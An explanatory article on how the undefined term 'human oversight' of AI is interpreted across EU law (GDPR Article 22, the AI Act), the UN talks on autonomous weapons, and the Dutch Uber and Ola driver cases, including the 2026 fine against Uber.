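# What human oversight of AI should mean: how civil society, industry and academics interpret an undefined term

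## What the rules say about human oversight, and what they leave open

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people monitoring an AI system and being able to intervene. The European Union requires it by law for many systems that affect people's jobs, benefits, health or liberty, and dozens of governments have endorsed it in international principles. Hardly any of these laws and principles define it. Campaign groups, trade unions, companies, standards committees and academics have supplied their own meanings, which conflict.

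Suppose an employer's software scores several hundred CVs and marks most of them for rejection. A recruiter spends a few seconds on each name and approves every rejection. She has the authority to disagree, and no rejection goes out until she approves it. Whether this counts as human oversight of each decision depends on which rule applies, and most of the rules don't address the question.

### The main texts

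Much of the European vocabulary for human oversight comes from the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group set up by the European Commission published in 2019. The group described three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, though the group thought this was often neither possible nor desirable. With a human on the loop, people can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system in operation. A human in command can oversee the system's overall activity, including its social and economic effects, and decide when and how to use it.

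In common usage the first two terms are narrower. A person is in the loop if they must act before the system produces a decision, and on the loop if the system acts by default but they can step in to change or stop it (some researchers now define the difference in causal terms). The recruiter is in the loop by this test whether or not she reads the CV, because the label describes only her place in the process.

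The international principles are looser. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under them, organisations should have safeguards such as a capacity for human agency and oversight. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' culture and science agency, agreed on a broader recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Under it, oversight includes public oversight as well as supervision by individuals, and people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. Academics call the wider idea institutional oversight, meaning control of an AI system by organisations, regulators or democratic bodies. Neither text is legally binding or would help the rejected applicant much.

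Her first binding protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still offer "the right to obtain human intervention" and a chance to contest the outcome. As Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out, the law came without guidance on how to judge the quality of that later review. Article 22 also sets no minimum for what a person must do before a decision no longer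 counts as "solely" automated.

The EU AI Act of 2024 has far more detail. Its strictest requirements short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, a category that includes software for recruiting and selecting staff. Article 14 is mainly a duty on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer, the person whose task this is, must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

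- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police, border and asylum uses. Article 26 covers the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system under their own authority (here, the employer). Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

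These rules cover what overseers must be able to do, but leave open how much of it they must actually do. The Act sets no minimum time per file, no maximum caseload, and no rule on whether the recruiter must look at every rejection or only a sample. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, add that it has no provisions on how long oversight should last or on oversight by the organisation as a whole. Article 3 defines terms from "provider" to "floating-point operation", but not human oversight. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue that Article 14 expects too much of overseers, because it presumes people with almost superhuman capacities who can monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and judge when to stop a system they may not fully understand.

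The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, amends the AI Act but does not define human oversight or change Article 14 or Article 26. It rewrites the definition of a safety component and adds definitions of small and mid-sized companies. It also changes the duty of providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Corrêa and colleagues had listed the literacy rule among the Act's safeguards against overseers who rely too much on the machine or know too little to challenge it. The change weakens that safeguard, although Article 26 still requires competence and training for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

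### Two legal jobs

Under the GDPR, the recruiter's click can take the rejection outside Article 22, which applies only to solely automated decisions. Lawyers usually call a person's part in a single decision "human involvement", and if the recruiter's involvement counts as meaningful, the rejection is not solely automated. Employers therefore have a legal reason to include a person and a financial reason to have that person work fast. The obvious danger is token involvement, in which a person formally approves the machine's output without really reviewing it or having real power to change it. Uber and Ola drivers have fought in the Dutch courts over how much involvement counts as meaningful.

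Under the AI Act, human oversight is one of several requirements that apply once a system is classified as high-risk, and having a human involved does not exempt a system from the others. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because a stand-alone system is classified by its intended purpose, which a human in the process cannot change.

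The human's role still matters in one narrow way. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system on the high-risk list if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, or does preparatory work. Providers may cite the type and degree of human involvement as evidence that a task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement on completed human work. Adding a human to the workflow is not enough to get the exemption, and it is never available for a system that profiles people. Scoring applicants on how well they would do a job would ordinarily count as profiling, so the hiring tool in the example is very unlikely to qualify.

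Law firms have passed the message on to employers. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* warns them not to assume that a human in the loop changes the outcome, and lists CV filtering and candidate evaluation among the uses in scope. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) notes that tools which materially influence employment decisions may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision.

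Human review therefore has different consequences under the two laws. If a recruiter reviews each file properly, the rejections fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the AI Act's duties still apply. If she approves the rejections without proper review, her employer may face liability under both laws, for solely automated decisions under the GDPR and for poor oversight under the AI Act.

Article 22 falls on both sides of this division, because an organisation that uses one of its exceptions may have to provide human intervention as a safeguard. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, takes another approach. It lets a platform remove a post automatically, but appropriately qualified staff must take part in handling the user's complaint. Schwemer and Koivisto, writing on Verfassungsblog, distinguish between oversight of a system, intervention when automation fails, and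 review after the fact. They suggest that EU lawmakers define each of these once for use across all three laws, which has not yet happened.

The guidelines are also only a draft. The Commission opened a consultation on them on 19 May 2026, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of the year as the target for a final version. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also cover only classification. The Commission promises separate guidelines on the requirements themselves, where any official account of adequate oversight would have to appear. The Omnibus widened that assignment to include the deployer's duties in Article 26 as well as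 Article 14.

### When the duties apply

The AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. For the stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, the Omnibus moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, it moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union said the main reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

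Many systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even after the rules take effect, because a system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer who buys a hiring tool in 2027 could keep using it for years with no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent overseer. Public authorities and the providers of systems intended for them must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the designs don't change.

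For products, the Omnibus also lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where sectoral safety law gives equivalent protection. The Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must add matching ones to the machinery rules by August 2028. The rules for overseeing an industrial robot may therefore end up in a different text from those for overseeing a recruiter's software.

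### What the human is for

Whether a few seconds are enough also depends on why the law requires a person to be involved. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticise policymakers for rarely giving a reason, and argue that without one nobody can tell whether adding a human has worked. They identify nine possible roles for that person.

The most familiar is correction. A person may catch plain errors, adjust a sound general recommendation to an unusual case, or counteract bias. Their example is a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment benefit fraud and, if they did not answer its questionnaires, started taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those involving a human reviewer. The two figures cover different sets of cases, so the gap does not reliably measure what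 reviewers add, but 44% is still a very high error rate for a process that includes human review.

Other roles also take real work. In a resilience role, a person takes over when the system fails, as a pilot does when the autopilot fails. In a justificatory role, a person gives reasons to those affected by a decision, which some algorithms cannot do. A friction role differs because its purpose is to slow the system down. For example, requiring a person to approve every trade would slow high-frequency trading.

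Dignity is harder to define. On the strong version of the argument, letting a machine decide something important in a person's life treats that person as an object, and having a human decide shows respect in itself. On the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find easier to accept, the human protects dignity only by doing something useful, such as considering individual circumstances or letting people contest the result. The recruiter might barely satisfy the strong version, but she doesn't satisfy the weaker one.

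It is fair to hold a person accountable for a final decision if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make it, but the law can also blame someone who has none of these. The researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge", because she takes on legal and moral responsibility when something goes wrong. In 2017, ten sailors died when the US Navy destroyer John McCain collided with another ship. The destroyer's new navigation system had let helmsmen transfer steering control without knowing it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, and went on to commit nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and warns against laws that turn people into scapegoats.

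The remaining roles require little more than a person's presence. A "stand-in" shows that somebody has done something about automation, whether or not it helps. A "warm body" preserves a human job. An interface role links the system to its users, which can help them. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins. The recruiter would serve well as a stand-in or a liability sponge, but would be nearly useless at correcting errors.

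Article 14 does state that oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which best fits correction and resilience. This purpose is narrower than the reasons people usually give for oversight. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the 2019 Ethics Guidelines tied oversight to human autonomy, but that the Act does not state this aim. They also find hopes in the wider literature that overseers will reduce bias, bear responsibility and bring empathy to decisions, and conclude that the Act only partly supports these.

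Even where the aim of oversight is clear, a person may not be able to achieve it. Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old engineering shorthand for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm is bad at something humans are good at, so they add a human. But automation changes the human's work, often into long stretches of watching for rare failures, which people do badly. Automation bias makes this worse, and experiments with government algorithms have tested how well people resist it. Lawmakers acknowledged the bias by listing it in Article 14, but knowing about it doesn't ensure that a person will overcome it, particularly when they have several hundred CVs to review.

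### Who has proposed meanings

Groups that have tried to define human oversight want different things from it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have pressed for what they call "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Trade unions and gig workers want a named person who must explain a dismissal or pay cut and can reverse it. Companies are often concerned with how many staff they need and, especially in California, how much human involvement exempts a decision from the rules on automated decisions.

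Standards committees are less visible to the public but possibly more influential. European committees are drafting harmonised standards for the AI Act, which are technical standards that the Commission requested. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. The International Organization for Standardization is working on separate guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. Academics have offered definitions and tests of effective oversight, and some doubt that an individual overseer can provide it at all.

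## Autonomous weapons: the campaign for meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons noticed early that a promise of human control can mean very little. By 2013 the British government had promised to keep its weapons under human control at all times, but had not explained what that required. That April a small British organisation called Article 36 published a paper on the policy. It asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and to explain what such control would involve. (The group takes its name from a provision in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which makes states check whether new weapons are lawful.)

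Arms-control talks usually start by defining the weapon. Article 36 wanted states to define the human role in an attack first, because autonomy comes in degrees and nobody agrees where it begins. Landmines and homing torpedoes, for example, already strike without a further order. A government can also define the weapon so narrowly that nothing qualifies. British military doctrine at the time used "autonomous" only for systems that could understand a commander's higher intent. No machine could do that, so Britain could oppose autonomous weapons without giving anything up. If states first agreed on what people must do in an attack, any weapon that prevented this would be unacceptable, whatever technology it used.

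The words "individual attacks" matter too. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires commanders to judge for each attack whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. If a single "attack" could cover months of patrolling by a machine, one approval at the start would be enough, and commanders would make these judgments without knowing the circumstances of each strike.

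Article 36 helped found the coalition now called Stop Killer Robots, which launched the same month and adopted the phrase. Within a year, diplomats were using the phrase at the United Nations, and researchers had begun to disagree about its meaning.

### A ship's gun and a target list

Two cases show how the definitions differ. Many warships carry a radar-guided gun as a last defence against missiles. The American Phalanx, which entered service around 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming object by itself. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so nobody can review each shot. The crew are "on the loop" because they decide when to put the gun in automatic mode and can turn it off.

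Such guns can fire at the wrong target. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of radar decoys released by the battleship USS Missouri, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

The other case is a list of people whom software has scored on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. An analyst approves each name before anyone plans a strike. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, from the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used such a system, called Lavender, in the Gaza war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name. According to the magazine, the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

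Accounts of Lavender conflict, but in the arrangement the officers described, the analyst reviews names much as the recruiter reviews a queue of CVs, with far higher stakes. She is in the loop, since no strike goes ahead until she approves the name.

### What each definition requires

Article 36's fullest account is a 2016 briefing paper for UN delegates by Heather Roff, then at Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes, the organisation's director. They started from two premises that they expected most people to accept. A machine that applies force with no human control at all is unacceptable, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. Roff and Moyes then named four elements of meaningful human control:

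- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human judgment and action, and a potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

The gun does fairly well because it behaves predictably against fast objects over open water and the crew know what they want it to hit. It is weakest on timely intervention. Nobody can stop a particular burst, but the crew can shut the gun down before the next one, so the result depends on whether a person must be able to stop every shot. The target list does badly. An analyst who has 20 seconds to review a name and a score doesn't know why the software chose that person, and is very close to the button-presser in the second premise.

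Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had published a definition a year earlier, in a primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre had previously led the working group that drafted the US military's policy on autonomous weapons. Their definition has three components:

- human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons;
- they have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context;
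- designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have the training to control it.

Unlike Roff and Moyes, they don't ask for a chance to intervene after launch. This fits their view that a definition should start from how armed forces already use weapons, since a soldier can't call back a bullet or most missiles. The gun therefore passes easily, because switching it to automatic can be an informed, conscious decision. The target list fails if the analyst can't tell whether the person is a lawful target, even if her click is a conscious decision.

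The US Defense Department requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and doesn't use the word "meaningful". The requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, which does not define "appropriate". American officials have told other governments that the right level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that judgment is different from manual control. On this view, a commander who decides where, when and why to activate a weapon has exercised judgment even if nobody approves the individual targets.

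The directive covers the ship's gun almost explicitly. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials, but the 2023 version exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. The directive gives much less guidance on the target list. Software that only produces names is hard to call a weapon system, and even if the directive did apply, the word "appropriate" sets no minimum for how much time the analyst must take or how much they must know.

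The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop IHL, was more concrete. In May 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and also banning their use against people. For all other autonomous weapons it recommended a combination of:

- limits on the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature;
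- limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, so that people can exercise judgment and control over a specific attack;
- limits on the situations of use, for example to places without civilians or civilian objects;
- requirements for human-machine interaction, notably effective human supervision and timely intervention and deactivation.

Most of the control over the gun comes from limits set in advance, an idea that has since spread to AI agents. These limits work well for the gun because the missiles it targets are military by nature, its range is short, and the crew can restrict automatic mode to the minutes when they expect an attack. The crew would lose most of these safeguards if they left automatic mode on in a crowded strait and let the gun fire at small boats.

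The target list falls outside the ICRC's recommendations, which cover weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention. If the same software sent each name directly to a drone that found and killed the person, the ICRC would call for an outright ban. A 20-second review by an analyst is enough to take the system out of the strictest category, much as a recruiter's click to approve a rejection might take that decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

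The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, gave "meaningful human control" a theoretical basis in 2018. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for control over a machine. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The "tracing" condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

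Neither condition requires anyone to approve a shot. The gun satisfies tracking when it fires at missiles that threaten the ship, because that is the crew's reason for having it. The Jarrett's gun failed tracking when it fired at decoys. A gun satisfies tracing if the officer who chose automatic mode understood the gun and its likely mistakes.

The target list may fail both conditions. The legal test is whether a person is a fighter, but the software may respond to habits that only correlate with being one, such as changing phones often. The analyst doesn't understand the model, and its engineers may know little about how the army uses it. If nobody meets the tracing condition, the analyst's only role as overseer is to take the blame.

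The Delft account explains better than the others why a person's presence is not enough for meaningful human control, but it is also the hardest to turn into a rule. An inspector can check whether a weapon has an off switch or a time limit, but would struggle to check whether it responds to the relevant moral reasons, or to decide whose reasons are relevant when a designer and a commander disagree.

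These definitions differ, but none of them rules out the gun, even though it has no human in the loop. The target list does have a human in the loop, but it fails every definition that clearly applies to it.

### The objection that the phrase is too vague

Soldiers must be able to tell from a rule of war what they may do, and critics doubt that they could if the rule were "meaningful human control". The United States objected to similar wording at the UN in June 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it wanted a unified understanding of the law, not "a subjective approach that varies in its implementation depending on the state". The objection is odd, since US policy itself rests on the word "appropriate". But an officer who is unsure about an American directive can ask the Pentagon, while there may be no authority that can settle a treaty's meaning for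 everyone.

Austria replied that the concept stays close to existing law, which already links control to predictability, and that a new technology can justify a new concept. Article 36 had answered the criticism years earlier. It argued that states would still have to decide which kinds of control they required if "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" replaced "meaningful", and that the adjective was a way to get them to decide.

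International humanitarian law already relies on open terms. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" civilian harm, and no treaty puts a number on either. These examples show that a vague term can be law, but they are weaker support for "meaningful human control", because armed forces and courts have spent decades working out what "feasible" and "excessive" mean in practice and have hardly begun to do the same for this term.

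The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who later co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, argued in 2016 that "meaningful human control" had drawn such wide support partly because governments didn't agree on what it required. She saw an advantage in this vagueness, since imprecise language can keep negotiations going and leave room for technology to change. But a loose reading could also weaken existing protections, so she proposed that no interpretation should require less than international humanitarian law already does.

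### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts has led the talks since 2017. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group's 2023 report already dealt with limits on a weapon's targets, duration and scope. From 2024 the group worked on a draft called the "rolling text".

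In comments on the draft, Article 36 (2024) predicted that states would weaken it and probably fail to agree on it. They did weaken it, but they agreed on it two years later.

The campaign's phrase did not become the standard in the draft. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, had "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. By the summer of 2026 the key provision was paragraph 36 of the group's draft report, on human judgment and control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists its main components:

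- oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess legal and ethical questions;
- limits on what the weapon may attack, where, for how long, how many times and on what scale;
- a bar on any change to the weapon's targets or mission settings unless a person makes it;
- an ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

This is close to the ICRC's 2021 list, and it spells out the "timely intervention" that Roff and Moyes wanted. Campaigners had lost the word "meaningful" but kept much of the substance they wanted. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) had urged states to keep every element related to meaningful human control, including measures to help users understand how a weapon functions.

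The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) accepted the draft as a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations, but found two serious gaps. The draft did not ban weapons that target people, and it no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC illustrated the second gap with the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily. The bus may be a lawful target while they are on board, but it could be back in civilian use by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it. This risk is much lower for a tank or a warship.

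At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel welcomed the change because the old order could suggest continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Britain also liked it, since armies use many forms of control besides a person's direct control. Pakistan objected that separating "human" from "control" might let someone argue that a machine could control itself. Norway was also sceptical, but would accept the new order if the rest of the text kept the substance.

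Ireland wanted people to keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore responded with the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that the proposal didn't require constant control, only that a person be able to apply a judgment to the weapon whenever the law calls for one. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly argued that international humanitarian law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

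This answers Singapore's objection fairly well. A crew can control a gun's effects by choosing when and where to activate it, as long as they also turn it off when circumstances change, such as when a friendly aircraft approaches. Pakistan pointed out that if the law required only the first of these decisions, a commander could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that a weapon would comply with the law, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards.

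Governments also disagreed about whether the listed measures were duties. Israel wanted to introduce them with the words "where appropriate", and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. The ICRC considered all of them a minimum. It noted that they set no maximum area or duration, and that some require only that a user "can" do something, so there was little room to weaken them further. The chair's revision had also dropped the limit on the number of engagements, because "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway and Nigeria wanted the limit back, as a practical way to ensure that a weapon would need renewed authorisation from a person.

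The group adopted its report by consensus at the end of the session. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the number of countries as 128. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result the following week, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, specifies how people exercise that control and judgment, and lists relevant measures. Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced late changes, some fundamental, and the deletion of important paragraphs.

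Governments had begun to interpret the new wording before they adopted it. On the final day, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. Russia said afterwards that human control was important, but that each state should choose its form. This supports Crootof's point about vagueness. The loose wording helped governments to agree, but they still disagree about whether it obliges them to do anything new.

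The text also covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The chair recorded that a system is judged by what it can do, not what it was designed to do, so the ship's gun would seem to be covered. The target-list software is not covered, because it never fires anything. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, had warned that states might be missing a chance to connect these talks with wider discussions of military AI. A treaty based on the text could regulate the gun in detail but leave the analyst's 20-second check to general international humanitarian law.

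The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without starting treaty negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among the powers that blocked negotiations. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Governments will decide only after that whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

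Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The September wording is weaker than that, and no treaty yet requires any state to follow it.

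## Uber and Ola drivers: when a human decision counts under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR already binds companies across the EU, unlike the UN text on autonomous weapons. Judges have therefore had to decide, case by case, how much a person must do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated. They have addressed this question most fully in disputes between ride-hailing companies and drivers who lost their accounts.

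In guidelines revised in February 2018, before these cases began, the EU's data protection authorities warned companies not to avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". An employee who routinely applies a machine's output, with no real influence on the result, doesn't count as human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

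The recruiter would probably fail this test, because she can't consider all the relevant data in a few seconds. A harder case would be a colleague who reads every CV carefully but still agrees with the software 98% of the time, either because the software is good or because she has stopped thinking independently. The guidelines don't set an acceptable rate of disagreement. They also don't specify what a company must show if someone challenges its account of the review, which was the deciding question in the Uber case.

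### What the first court accepted

The drivers came mostly from Britain, but sued in Amsterdam because the company behind Uber's app is Dutch. Their union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), had seen more than a thousand drivers accused of fraud since 2018 and removed without a chance to appeal, according to HRreview's *Uber taken to court after firing drivers using automated algorithms*. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain the data companies hold on them, supported the litigation. Its founder, the former Uber driver James Farrar, also led the union.

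Four of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. The allegations included that drivers had posed as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, and had manipulated the app to select expensive rides. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions and that nobody had heard their side.

Uber replied that its software only raised a signal. It said a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience, and two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021 the district court accepted that this was "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim (van Helden, 2021, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*).

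That ruling is weak evidence of what Uber's staff did, because the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the team, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, considered the case clear-cut on these facts, since a whole team had taken the decisions. They thought a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation would be a much harder case.

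Uber's rival Ola lost part of its case on the same day. Ola's system deducted money from drivers when it classed a ride as invalid, and the court treated these deductions as automated decisions that significantly affected them. The court ordered Ola to explain the main criteria for the deductions and the part those criteria played. Gellert and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which a European court had recognised such a right to an explanation.

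The court found that some other systems did not affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply: Uber's matching of drivers to passengers, and Ola's earnings profiles and detection of irregularities. A company can therefore argue that Article 22 doesn't apply either because a human was involved in a decision or because the decision's effect wasn't significant enough, even if software made it alone.

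UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reported that in April 2021, in a separate case, the court ordered Uber to take back drivers because their dismissals could be regarded as solely automated. Uber had not appeared in that case and the court ruled by default, so the judgment provides little evidence of how the company's reviewers worked.

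### What the appeal court wanted to see

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal re-examined the two-person review in April 2023 and reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software called ERAF checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that staff then had to analyse facts beyond those the software supplied. As Uber described it, this procedure comes close to the 2018 test.

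The judges wanted evidence that human review had happened. Uber's privacy statement had told users that it deactivated suspected fraudsters by automated decision, as Biber (2024) notes in *Between Humans and Machines*. Its messages to the three drivers were vague about what they had done wrong, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted them before the decision. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team in Kraków had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

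The remaining driver lost. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

The ADCU later described the ruling as a finding that the human review was "nothing more than a symbolic act". This slightly overstates the ruling, because the judges found that Uber had failed to show otherwise, and the reviewers may have done more than the company could document. Either way, a written procedure won't be enough for other employers if they can't show what a reviewer did in the case at hand.

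The interview is a less convincing dividing line. The 2018 guidelines don't require a conversation, and an interviewer can listen to a driver and then do what the software recommended. Still, a conversation can give the reviewer facts that the software doesn't have, such as an innocent reason for several cancelled rides. A reviewer who sees only the software's evidence has much less reason to reach a different conclusion.

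Turner (2023), a barrister who had assisted the drivers' lawyer, saw the rejection of Uber's "humans in the loop" as the significant part of the judgments. The court also held that the GDPR's right to meaningful information about an automated decision's logic covers only solely automated decisions. If a person's involvement is enough to make a decision not solely automated, the driver therefore loses the right to this explanation as well as the protection of Article 22.

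*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the rulings, criticises this reading. It argues that an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally takes, and that the person affected has the same interest in understanding that decision. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. Article 86 of the AI Act has since addressed part of the problem by giving people a right to an explanation of many decisions that rely on a high-risk system, including those that a human takes.

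The appeal court ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight, and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold everything. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the company had mostly sent more information about its human reviewers and argued again that the decisions weren't automated. The penalties had reached €584,000 and were growing by €4,000 a day.

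### The 2026 fine

A separate complaint led to a much larger penalty. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained about Uber on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000.

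CNIL, the French authority that cooperated on the case, describes the finding in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber had deactivated some accounts temporarily over suspected fraud, and others temporarily or permanently over low customer ratings. The Dutch authority classed these as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention".

Uber disputes this and is appealing. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021, but that number doesn't include the fraud suspensions. The conduct took place from 2018 to 2022, and the authority accepts that it has stopped, according to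 PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

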